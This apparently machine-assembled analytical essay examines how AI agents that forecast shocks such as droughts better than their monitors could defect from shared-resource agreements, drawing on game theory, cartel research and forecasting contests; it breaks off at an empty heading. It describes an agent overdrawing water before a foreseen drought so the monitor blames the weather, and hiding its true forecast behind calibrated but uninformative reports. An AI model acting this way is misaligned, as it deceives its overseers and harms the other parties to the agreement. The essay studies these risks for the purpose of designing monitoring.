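# When AI agents forecast environmental shocks better than their monitors

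## How monitored cooperation works and what shocks do to it

AI agents are software systems that act for a person or an organisation over a period of time. They buy and sell, schedule deliveries and run equipment, and they increasingly deal with one another. Where several agents share a resource or trade in one market, the people behind them may want an agreement on how each will behave, such as a limit on how much each takes. An agent usually has to give something up to keep such an agreement. A monitor, which may be a person, an institution or another AI system, checks whether the agents comply, and the risk of detection is much of the reason they do. Defection means breaking the agreement for private gain in a way that harms the others.

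A shock is a sudden change in the environment that no agent caused, such as a drought, a price spike or a breakdown. It changes what the agents stand to gain, often changes what the monitor can see, and can ruin the evidence the monitor depends on. An agent that predicts shocks earlier or more accurately than its monitor has a forecasting advantage. It could defect shortly before a shock, and the shock would then seem to have caused the damage.

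### Two districts, one reservoir

Suppose one reservoir supplies a northern and a southern farming district. Each district leaves its pumping to an AI agent, and the districts have agreed on a monthly water quota for each agent. The monitor, the river authority, reads the water level at the end of each month but has no meters on the pumps, so it never sees how much either agent drew. When rainfall is normal and both agents stay within their quotas, the inflow replaces what they drew and the level ends the month where it began.

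Economists class such a reservoir as a common-pool resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the usual definition of this as a resource that many users share, that regenerates over time, and that is hard to exclude users from. Fisheries, aquifers and pastures are standard examples. Such resources tend to run down because a user who takes an extra unit gets all of the benefit but bears only part of the harm. The political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues showed that communities can still sustain them with monitoring and with sanctions that increase with the severity of the offence.

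Governments already have cases like the reservoir example in mind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by Australia's industry department, lists agents drawing water from a reservoir among the ways a shared resource can fail. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint will help, since agents that hold back lose out to agents that do not. They recommend enforceable limits and a system that prices or rations each extraction, which would otherwise go unobserved. For the reservoir, that would mean meters, which would show how much each agent drew. The authority in the example has no meters because many real monitors have to work without an equivalent.

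Researchers have tested AI agents on problems of this kind since at least 2024, when Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the equivalent of a polluted river basin. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that the best models of that time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. Later agents have done better when they have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four such agents held a shared pool near its capacity over twelve rounds, while unequal power brought earlier and more frequent collapse. An important difference from the reservoir is that agents in GovSim's fishery can tell by the end of the month who took too much. As *Social Priors* (2026) describes it, they choose their harvests privately and then see every individual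 catch.

### Why the threat of losing the agreement deters

If the two agents drew water only once, each would do best by overdrawing, whatever the other did. The incentives change in a repeated game, where the same players face the same choice period after period and can base their behaviour on what happened before. Each player weighs the future with a discount factor, δ, which lies between zero and one and measures how much a payoff next month is worth compared with the same payoff now. An agent with a δ near one is patient. Experimenters often interpret δ as the probability that the game continues for another round, which has much the same effect.

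Three payoffs decide whether the northern agent keeps its quota. Call R the reward it gets in a month when both agents keep the agreement, T the temptation, meaning what it gets by overdrawing while the southern agent keeps to its quota, and P the punishment, meaning what it gets in a month when neither does. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Now let the southern agent follow a harsh rule: keep the quota until somebody breaks it, then never keep it again. If the northern agent stays within its quota it collects R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it overdraws, it collects T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Comparing the two totals and rearranging gives the condition under which cooperation can hold:

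δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In words, the agent must care enough about later months for the cooperation it would lose to outweigh what it gains this month. This condition is harder to meet when the one-off gain is larger, and easier when a breakdown is more painful. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the condition from the same harsh rule, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to a person who plays repeatedly with an AI partner. Every term except T concerns the future, so an agent that expects a drought may use quite different values from one that does not.

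The condition predicts people's behaviour moderately well. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. In their seventh repeated game, 49 percent of participants opened with cooperation where the condition held, compared with 14 percent where it failed. Part of the reason that about half still defected where it held is that the condition leaves out what a player loses by cooperating while the other defects. A district that stays within its quota while its neighbour pumps freely can lose a harvest, and participants cooperated less when that kind of loss was larger. The condition is best read as a minimum, because agents need both a strong enough threat to sustain the agreement and enough trust in each other to begin it.

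### When the monitor sees only the water level

The harsh rule assumes that everyone notices a breach. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) distinguishes perfect monitoring, in which all players observe all actions, from public monitoring, in which they all observe the same, possibly noisy, signal. The reservoir is a case of public monitoring. Everyone can read its level, which depends on the rain as well as on the pumps.

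Economists worked out this problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. As Clarke (1983) recounts, George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that when firms cannot know the exact state of the market, apparent cheating may be just an outlying observation. Most later work builds on the model in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In this model, every firm sees the market price and knows its own output, but not the output of other firms. The price is what the total output would normally fetch, multiplied by a random demand factor that averages one and that no firm observes.

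The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its small share of the cartel's output. When the price falls below it, all of them switch for a fixed number of periods to the larger quantities each would choose if it considered only its own profit (Cournot quantities), and then they return to the agreement. A firm that produces a little extra earns more today, but it also makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger and start a price war that hurts every firm, including itself. The cartel holds when, at the agreed output, the extra profit equals the extra expected loss.

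With the balance right, no firm ever cheats, yet price wars still break out, each following a stretch of low demand. The firms know that low demand is the cause, but they punish anyway, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would start doing it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) has no random demand, and there the threat of punishment is so effective that nobody ever has to carry it out. When bad luck and cheating look alike, deterring cheating requires sometimes punishing firms that did not cheat.

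In the reservoir, draws take the place of output, the water level takes the place of price, and rainfall takes the place of demand. Suppose the authority sets a trigger level, and when the water falls below it, the quotas lapse for some months and each district pumps for itself. Each agent's quota is ten units a month, and the normal inflow is twenty. One month the level drops by five units. Only fifteen units may have flowed in while both agents kept to their quotas. The full twenty may have flowed in while the northern agent took fifteen, or the inflow may have been eighteen while the northern agent took thirteen. The authority sees the same five-unit drop in each case. If it learned the true inflow, it could work out the total draw, but not which agent had exceeded its quota. With the same information, the southern agent could work out the northern agent's draw by subtracting its own from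 the total.

The cartel model fits the river imperfectly in two ways. First, the firms in the cartel police one another, and once the others start a price war, each firm's best move is to join it. The river authority is not a player in the game and can choose other responses. Second, water carries over from month to month. Green and Porter's demand factor starts afresh each period, whereas a dry May leaves less water for June, and one dry month often follows another. A drought therefore hides an overdraw for longer than a single period of weak demand hides a cheating firm.

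One response to noise is to punish less readily, and people do this without prompting. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which Dal Bó and Fréchette review, a random device reversed players' choices, in most versions one time in eight. Strategies that waited before punishing, or that later returned to cooperation, accounted for 47 percent of behaviour without the noise and 74 percent with it. In the more formal approach of *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a statistical test on the record and retaliate only if honest play is unlikely to explain it. The paper proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes this way. For the reservoir, though, such a test needs an account of what honest months look like, and that account goes wrong in a drought. The authority can loosen its test to allow for dry months,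 which spares honest agents but also lets an agent overdraw more before it is punished.

Cartel models will recur here because economists have studied monitored cooperation more closely in cartels than almost anywhere else. Successful cooperation keeps water available to both districts in the reservoir example, but in a cartel it makes customers pay too much, so they should benefit if the cartel breaks down during a shock. Hammond and colleagues call such unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. They cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The way threats and temptation work in these models applies beyond cartels, but whether the cooperation is worth preserving has to be judged case by case.

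### Departures that are not defection

A shock can also give an agent good reason to change its behaviour. Legitimate adaptation is a change that the agreement allows, or would allow, because conditions have changed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a test in which agents need to adapt in this way. Five agents share a fishery in which the remaining stock doubles after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100 units, the lake can sustain a harvest of 50 units a round. In the harshest version, the capacity shrinks to 56, so the lake can sustain a harvest of only 28, while the five agents need 35 between them. If the group kept following an agreement to take 50 units a round, it would leave only six in the lake. These would double to twelve by the next round, and the next harvest would wipe out the stock that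 the agreement was meant to protect.

When a lake is running out, adaptation mostly means taking less water, which few would confuse with cheating. Droughts are harder to judge, because the districts might well have agreed that each may fill its emergency tanks when a drought is coming. Taking extra water could then be defection or legitimate adaptation, depending on what the agreement allows and what the agent had reason to expect when it started pumping.

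### A drought that only the agent sees coming

Now let the northern agent know in April that June will be dry, while the authority finds out in June. What changes?

Green and Porter rule this case out by assumption. No firm in their model observes the demand shocks, and no firm has private information that would let it judge its own returns better than its rivals could. Its rivals can therefore always work out what it will do, and a low price never makes them suspect it. The standard model in Wolitzky's survey similarly assumes that the signal players see depends only on what they did in that period, and in the same way every period. Under these assumptions, bad luck is equally likely to suspend the agreement in any month, and an agent decides how much to draw based on that average risk. With a good forecast, the agent can use the risk for this particular June instead. If it expects the quotas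 to lapse in June anyway, the threat of losing them may be a rather weak deterrent in May. And when the authority reads a low level in June, the drought explains it well enough.

Hammond and colleagues list this general kind of gap, which they call information asymmetry, as one of seven factors that make failures among AI agents more likely. It arises when interacting agents know different amounts about something that bears on their joint action, as when a used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer. They argue that information is a strategic asset, so a self-interested party will tend to guard any advantage it has. They also include the depletion of a common resource among the conflicts that can result when agents' goals differ.

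Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, borrow a framework from economics for the same difficulty. A principal hands a task to an agent that knows more than the principal does, and the gap between what the principal wanted and what happens is called the agency loss. The framework separates hidden action, such as an employee's unobserved idleness, from hidden information, such as the true condition of a used car. An unmetered overdraw is clearly hidden action. Rauba and colleagues would also classify a forecast that a deployed agent makes and withholds as hidden action, because they reserve hidden information mainly for what an agent conceals about itself before it gets the job. They answer the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything by arguing that full observation takes substantial resources,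 and that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the gap in any given case still has to be measured.

The reservoir case is harder than theirs because the northern agent works for the northern district, which may be happy with the extra water. The agent can serve its principal faithfully and still break the agreement, and the south bears the loss. Training the agent to be more loyal to the northern district would not help the southern one. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

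## What it means to forecast better than a monitor

In the reservoir example, the northern agent knew in April that June would be dry, about two months before the river authority found out. An agent can also have advantages over its monitor that have little to do with timing, and how the monitor can respond depends on the kind of advantage.

### Four kinds of advantage

A longer lead time means the agent has a usable warning before the monitor does. Greater accuracy means that when both forecast the same event on the same day, the agent's probabilities tend to be closer to what happens. For example, in early May the agent might put the chance of a dry June at 82 percent while the authority puts it at 10. Private data are facts the monitor can't access, such as readings from moisture sensors on the northern farms. An agent with a better model of how the world works draws better conclusions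 from facts they both have. It might predict more accurately how much a thin snowpack in the hills will reduce the river's flow two months later.

An agent may forecast earlier or more accurately than the authority monitoring it because the agent has private data or a better model. If the authority sees only a string of good forecasts, it can't tell whether it lacks the sensor readings or a good hydrologist to match them.

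Companies that build AI forecasters look for both. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its AI access to paywalled specialist datasets, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a less obvious edge in its own evaluations. A model with more recent training data can search more precisely because that data covers more of the current news, even if it contains nothing about the outcomes. That would look like superior skill, although a monitor might match it by switching to a newer model.

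An agent that causes the event it predicts has none of these advantages. If the northern agent opens a sluice upstream and drains the river, it will predict the shortage perfectly, but the shortage isn't a shock, because a shock is by definition a change that no agent caused. The test is whether the event would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A forecasting record can't show this, because it would look the same whether the agent caused the events or was very good at forecasting them.

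An agent can also foresee a shortage and cause part of it. Suppose 20 units flow into the reservoir in May and only 12 in June. The southern agent takes its quota of ten units in both months, while the northern agent takes 15 in May and ten in June. The reservoir ends June 13 units lower than it began May. The drought accounts for eight of those units, and the northern agent, which had no effect on the weather, accounts for the other five.

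### How much warning is enough

Suppose the authority needs three weeks to prepare for a drought by cutting the quotas or putting temporary meters on the pumps. The agent forecasts a dry spell eight weeks ahead, but the authority doesn't learn of it until it begins. If the authority had known what the agent knew, it could have prepared with five weeks to spare. If the agent had forecast the dry spell only ten days ahead, the authority would have been too late even if it had received the forecast that same day.

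The agent's lead time matters for prevention only if it exceeds the time the monitor needs to respond. If the lead is shorter, the monitor is too slow for a better forecast to help. The agent may still profit, since it can switch on a pump within hours. Against a ten-day lead, it would help to respond faster or to agree in advance on a rule that tightens the quotas automatically.

Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out because the atmosphere is chaotic, the Hindustan Times notes, so an ordinary weather forecast cannot give this authority its three weeks' notice. An agent that predicts in April that June will be dry must be relying on something that changes more slowly than the weather, such as snow or soil moisture.

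Some people can forecast much further ahead than others. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes how the winning group put its top performers each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". According to the Hindustan Times's account of the paper, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The group's forecasters were volunteers from around the world, so the gap probably owes more to judgement and teamwork than to private data.

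*Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) gives a similar comparison, though its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' services. In its data, ordinary users of the company's public site made larger errors 30 days before a question closed than superforecasters made at any point up to 300 days before.

These comparisons also show how accuracy turns into lead time. If one forecaster is more accurate than another however far ahead they forecast, their warnings become reliable enough to act on sooner. However, the 240 extra days are one group of people's lead over another in forecasting world events, so we can infer little from them about how far ahead of a river authority an AI agent would be.

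### Scoring an alarm

Suppose a shock hits the reservoir in 10 percent of months. The northern agent gets an alarm, also in 10 percent of months. A shock then has probability 0.82, and in a month without an alarm it has probability 0.02. Over 1,000 months, the expected numbers are:

| | Months | Shocks | Agent's honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| No alarm | 900 | 18 | 2% |
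| All months | 1,000 | 100 | |

The alarm catches 82 of the 100 shocks and gives 18 false warnings. The authority has no such signal and puts the chance of a shock at 10 percent every month.

The usual way to compare the two is the Brier score, which decided the intelligence tournaments. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains how it works: take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. Averaging over all forecasts gives a score on which lower is better. (Some contests add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure below.)

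When an event really does have probability p and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p(1 − p). In months with an alarm, the agent therefore expects 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, and in the other months 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Weighting these by how often they occur gives

0.1 × 0.1476 + 0.9 × 0.0196 = 0.0324

The authority expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, nearly three times as much.

The agent and the authority are both well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often shocks occur. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of a shock in each of many months, about 10 percent of those months should have one. The authority is perfectly calibrated, so its officials could check their forecasts against the record for years and find nothing wrong, even though the agent forecasts shocks far better.

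They lack resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate the occasions when an event happens from those when it doesn't. To calculate it, take how often shocks follow each forecast, subtract the overall rate, square the result and average. For the agent that is

0.1 × (0.82 − 0.10)² + 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.0576

It is zero for the authority, because the authority always forecasts the overall rate. The difference of 0.0576 equals the gap between their Brier scores.

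An agent can have the same resolution and still score worse. If it forecast a shock with 100% probability after every alarm and 0% otherwise, it would separate the months just as well, but its score would rise to 0.036 because its forecasts would be overconfident. On average it does best by giving its true probabilities, so the Brier score is a natural basis for paying for honest forecasts.

The Brier score does not depend on when a forecast was made. A forecast made the night before a drought scores the same as one made two months earlier if both give the drought the same probability, so anyone who wants to measure an agent's lead time also has to record the date of each forecast.

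### How well AI systems forecast now

The platform Metaculus has run tournaments since 2024, now called FutureEval, that compare AI forecasting bots with professionals it selects for their record on the site. Each season, it picks the ten best bots by their results on separate questions and compares their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

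Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the six seasons in which professionals took part:

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
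| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the teams were equal. A high p-value doesn't prove that the teams are equal, but the spring figures make a large difference unlikely. The 95 percent interval in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) runs from −4.87 to 2.37, far from the 2025 scores. The change from spring to summer was too small to count as further progress (p = 0.784). As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

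Individual professionals have done better against the bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

FutureEval measures each forecast's accuracy at one moment, when the question closes. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, comes closer to rewarding lead time because it gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. An AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Another AI came second, with people third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reports. The developer of the winning AI spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, which suggests that neither an agent's owner nor its monitor needs a large budget to forecast well.

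The result of one Cup is weak evidence on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, notes that the Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. The entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Together with FutureEval, though, the Cup result makes it hard to argue that the best AI systems are clearly worse than good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

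A third comparison is ForecastBench, which sets AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

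Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, even though discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. The objection is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. FutureEval avoids this weakness because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and can comment on one another's forecasts.

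Another criticism bears directly on whether an agent could forecast better than its monitor. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the platform's current estimate, usually a market price, along with the question. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 36 cents, the market's estimate of the event's chance is about 36 percent. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the market price on these questions. It found that 442 did significantly worse and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

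The test was slightly harder because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did best, and each would have passed if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Still, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50 percent to every question earns 50.

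An agent that mostly repeats a public market price has no advantage over a monitor that can read the same price. AI systems look stronger on ForecastBench's other questions, which are about figures tracked over time, such as exchange rates or share prices. In an early ranking based only on those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters. An agent that runs pumps or buys electricity works with figures of that kind all day, and there is often no betting market on their future values.

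### What the contests leave out

None of these contests compares an agent with its own monitor. An agent that can match ten professional forecasters might forecast much better than an official who reads a gauge once a month, or worse than an authority with its own hydrologists and forty years of records. To find out whether an agent forecasts better than its monitor, both would have to forecast the same shocks at the same time.

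The contests also average over many questions, while a few bad months matter most to a monitor. Suppose a shock happens in one month out of a hundred. A forecaster who gives the correct 1 percent every time has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always rules the shock out has an expected score of 0.01, so their contest results would be almost the same.

Rare events also give forecasters less practice. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated and that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback. At one shock every ten months, ten years of records would contain only about twelve shocks. An agent that is excellent at forecasting next week's inflow could therefore still be quite unproven on droughts.

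There is little evidence from any single field under stress, and the clearest case concerns interest rates. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung sharply towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. The company says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Fed's rate decisions in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. In the bank example, people were judging the consequences of a shock that everyone had already seen, so it isn't evidence of who could have predicted the shock. Local droughts and spikes in power prices would need a separate test, with the forecasts fixed beforehand.

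An agent considering defection also has to predict the consequences of its own choice. For example, it may need to predict whether the authority will blame the weather if the agent overdraws in May and June turns out dry. This is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another blog post from 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post appeared. The experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. An agent could therefore be very good at predicting a drought but rather poor at predicting whether it would get away with defecting.

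Contest entrants also want to do well, so they submit their best forecasts. An agent that intends to exploit a drought has strong reason to hide its best forecasts. It could withhold the alarm and tell the authority "10 percent" every month. Its reported forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated and score 0.09, the same as the authority's own.

### Whether "asymmetric understanding" adds anything

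So far, the authority has lacked a forecast that it would have understood immediately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI can create a deeper gap. Under asymmetric information, one party knows more than the other, but both describe the world in the same terms. Two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision, but both know what "a hike" means. Under asymmetric understanding, one party can reliably predict the other's responses, while the other's best account of the first party is systematically wrong.

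By Brunnermeier's standard, someone understands a matter, relative to a particular question, if learning more about the underlying mechanism would not change their answer. That answer must also hold under the interventions the question is about, so a good record of prediction under the current rules may not be enough.

His main example is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which expert commentators at first took for a mistake. The commentators knew the rules and could see the whole board, so they did not lack data. Once they had worked out the logic of the move, the asymmetry between them and the program disappeared.

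The distinction adds little for forecasting the shock itself. Suppose the northern agent's alarms depend on a pattern in the sensor data that no hydrologist can explain. The authority could still use them if it had a record showing that shocks followed 82 percent of them. Brunnermeier makes much the same point about aspirin, which doctors prescribed for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. They could rely on its observed effects because those were stable and because a drug, like a drought, does not adapt its behaviour or fabricate evidence about itself.

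The agent might, and the distinction is more useful when the authority tries to predict what the agent will do. A system trained on a lot of human writing may have a good idea of how officials respond to a dry spell. The officials may have no comparable idea of how the agent decides when to pump, and they might misread its behaviour in May as badly as the commentators misread AlphaGo's move. Brunnermeier also connects his concept to research on unawareness, where someone hasn't considered a possibility at all. An authority that has never considered that an algal bloom could make the water unusable has no forecast for it, not even a low one, and the districts' agreement probably has no clause for it.

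Even so, the basic reservoir case doesn't need the concept of asymmetric understanding. Any farmer would recognise a plan to pump before a drought, and an authority that saw the alarm would immediately see the temptation. Brunnermeier separates asymmetric understanding from cases where both players share the same map and one merely thinks a few steps further ahead. He presents his analysis as a speculative look at extreme scenarios. In an extreme version of the reservoir case, the agent's pumping would follow a strategy that no official could understand, even with the agent's forecast in front of them.

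## Why advance knowledge of a shock can make defection pay

An early drought warning gives the northern agent a reason to overdraw only if the drought changes what the agent would gain or lose by doing so. A drought can do this in three ways. It makes water scarcer, so an extra unit in the northern tanks may be worth more. It may suspend the quotas or end the agreement, which leaves the agent with less cooperation to lose. It also gives the authority an innocent explanation for a low reservoir, so the agent is more likely to get away with overdrawing.

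A single drought can have all of these effects at once, but a remedy for one may not address the others. For instance, meters on the pumps would expose an overdraw, but they wouldn't make the water less valuable or the agreement more likely to survive.

### The shock raises the gain from cheating

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study a cartel whose members, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, learn each period's demand before setting their prices. The firms are identical, have constant costs, and set prices over infinitely many periods. Demand in each period is an independent random draw. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, but from then on all the firms charge cost and earn no profit.

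Suppose N firms each earn Π when they all charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the others earns about NΠ instead, so it gains (N − 1)Π, and that gain grows with demand. It loses the discounted value of its future cartel profits, which Rotemberg and Saloner call K. K is the same in a boom as in a slump because today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Cheating on the monopoly price therefore pays whenever (N − 1)Π is greater than K, which can happen in a large enough boom.

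The cartel's best response is to lower its price during the boom until each firm earns K/(N − 1). At that point cheating no longer pays, so no firm ever cheats. Beyond a certain level of demand, the price falls as demand rises, which is good for customers.

That solution works only because every firm sees the boom. If one firm saw it alone, the others would have no reason to lower their prices, and the informed firm would face the full temptation to defect. The reservoir agreement has the same weakness. If both districts and the authority knew that water would soon be more valuable, they could let each district fill its tanks a little. But they can't adjust for a drought that only the northern agent expects.

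The reservoir agents choose quantities, not prices, and Rotemberg and Saloner's result is weaker for quantities. In one of their examples, higher demand reduces the temptation to defect, although it always increases the temptation when the demand and cost curves are straight lines. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, cites earlier work in which firms with little spare capacity gain less by cheating in a boom because they can't serve the extra customers. Similarly, a northern agent whose pumps already run at full speed can do little to exploit its forecast.

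Rotemberg and Saloner found some support in the cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to New York. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments of wheat among the seven they examined. Cheap freight during a price war would attract wheat, so a better clue is how long the competing lake route was closed between April and December. It was closed for 69, 58 and 61 days in those three years, and for 35, 35, 58 and 50 days in the other four. The pattern fits, but it comes from one cartel over seven years. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which examines US manufacturing, finds little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it does find that prices move against the business cycle more in industries with high profit margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

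### The shock leaves less to lose

In that model, a boom does not help firms predict later demand. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) instead assumes that demand rises to a single peak and falls again in a regular cycle that every firm knows. Firms still set prices and have constant costs, so a price war leaves them with no profit at any level of demand.

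Suppose two firms in a cartel each earn 1, 2, 3 and 2 over four seasons, in a repeating cycle. In either of the seasons worth 2, a firm that undercuts the other gains 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future profits it would give up are worth 8.5 when demand is rising and 7.5 when demand is falling. Current demand is the same in both seasons, but the best season is one season away when demand is rising and three away when it is falling.

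Haltiwanger and Harrington find that cheating brings the largest immediate gain in a boom, but that firms have the most difficulty colluding in a recession because they have less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, the cartel's price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* links this result to the earlier model. The cartel's prices may move with the cycle when fast growth tends to follow fast growth, and against it when growth tends to reverse. Dry months often come in runs, so an agent that forecasts a drought learns about its longer-term prospects as well as next month's price of water.

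Petrol stations seem to look ahead in this way. In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1996) studied 43 cities over 72 months. Holding current demand and costs fixed, they found that margins were higher when the next month's demand was likely to be higher. This is consistent with stations holding to high prices more firmly when they have more future profit to lose.

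A firm can also value future profits less because it becomes less patient. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, finds that these cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found an effect for individual firms' discount rates but not for market interest rates. If that is right, a cartel's other members may not be able to easily observe the pressure on a firm to defect.

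A bad month ahead doesn't always weaken an agreement. The agent compares what it would get in June with and without the agreement, and the shock may change both amounts. Fabra shows that Haltiwanger and Harrington's conclusion can reverse when firms have little capacity. In a boom, such firms sell nearly everything they can produce even during a price war, so the threat of one is weak. In a recession, they have spare capacity to punish a cheat, so the threat is stronger.

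Something similar could happen at the reservoir. If June will be so dry that both districts lose their crops anyway, the northern agent has little to protect by keeping the agreement. But if careful sharing in June would save both harvests, the agreement is worth more in a drought than in a wet month, so forecasting a drought gives the agent a reason to keep it.

### The shock hides the act

*Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (Vollaard, 2017) reports that ships in the Dutch part of the North Sea illegally discharge more oil after sunset. Coast Guard aircraft can find a slick by radar at night, but an observer on board can't confirm by eye what it is, so a defendant can contest the evidence in court. Because the time of sunset changes with the seasons, Vollaard could separate evasion from ships' ordinary daily routines.

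Some American air-quality monitors are just as predictable, since they sample once every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. The difference arose because places briefly cut their pollution on sampling days, especially when they were at high risk of breaking the federal standard.

The case closest to a forecasting advantage is US air pollution monitoring, where the supervised party often predicts the bad days itself. States measure their own air pollution to show that they meet federal standards, and in many states the same agency also forecasts pollution. The federal government typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and it ignores the missing days.

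Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether readings go missing when agencies expect dirty air in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. They used public pollution alerts as a record of what the agencies expected. A monitor in Jersey City normally produced readings on 88 percent of its scheduled days, but its rate was 28 percentage points lower on the days of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014. Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Among monitors in the same state, those in counties already failing the standards were 64 percent more likely to show the pattern.

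Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. The timing alone doesn't rule that out, but the link with failing counties makes it less convincing as a general explanation. The agencies could also switch off the instrument, which the northern agent can't do. It has to wait for the weather to make the authority's reading ambiguous.

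### A worked example

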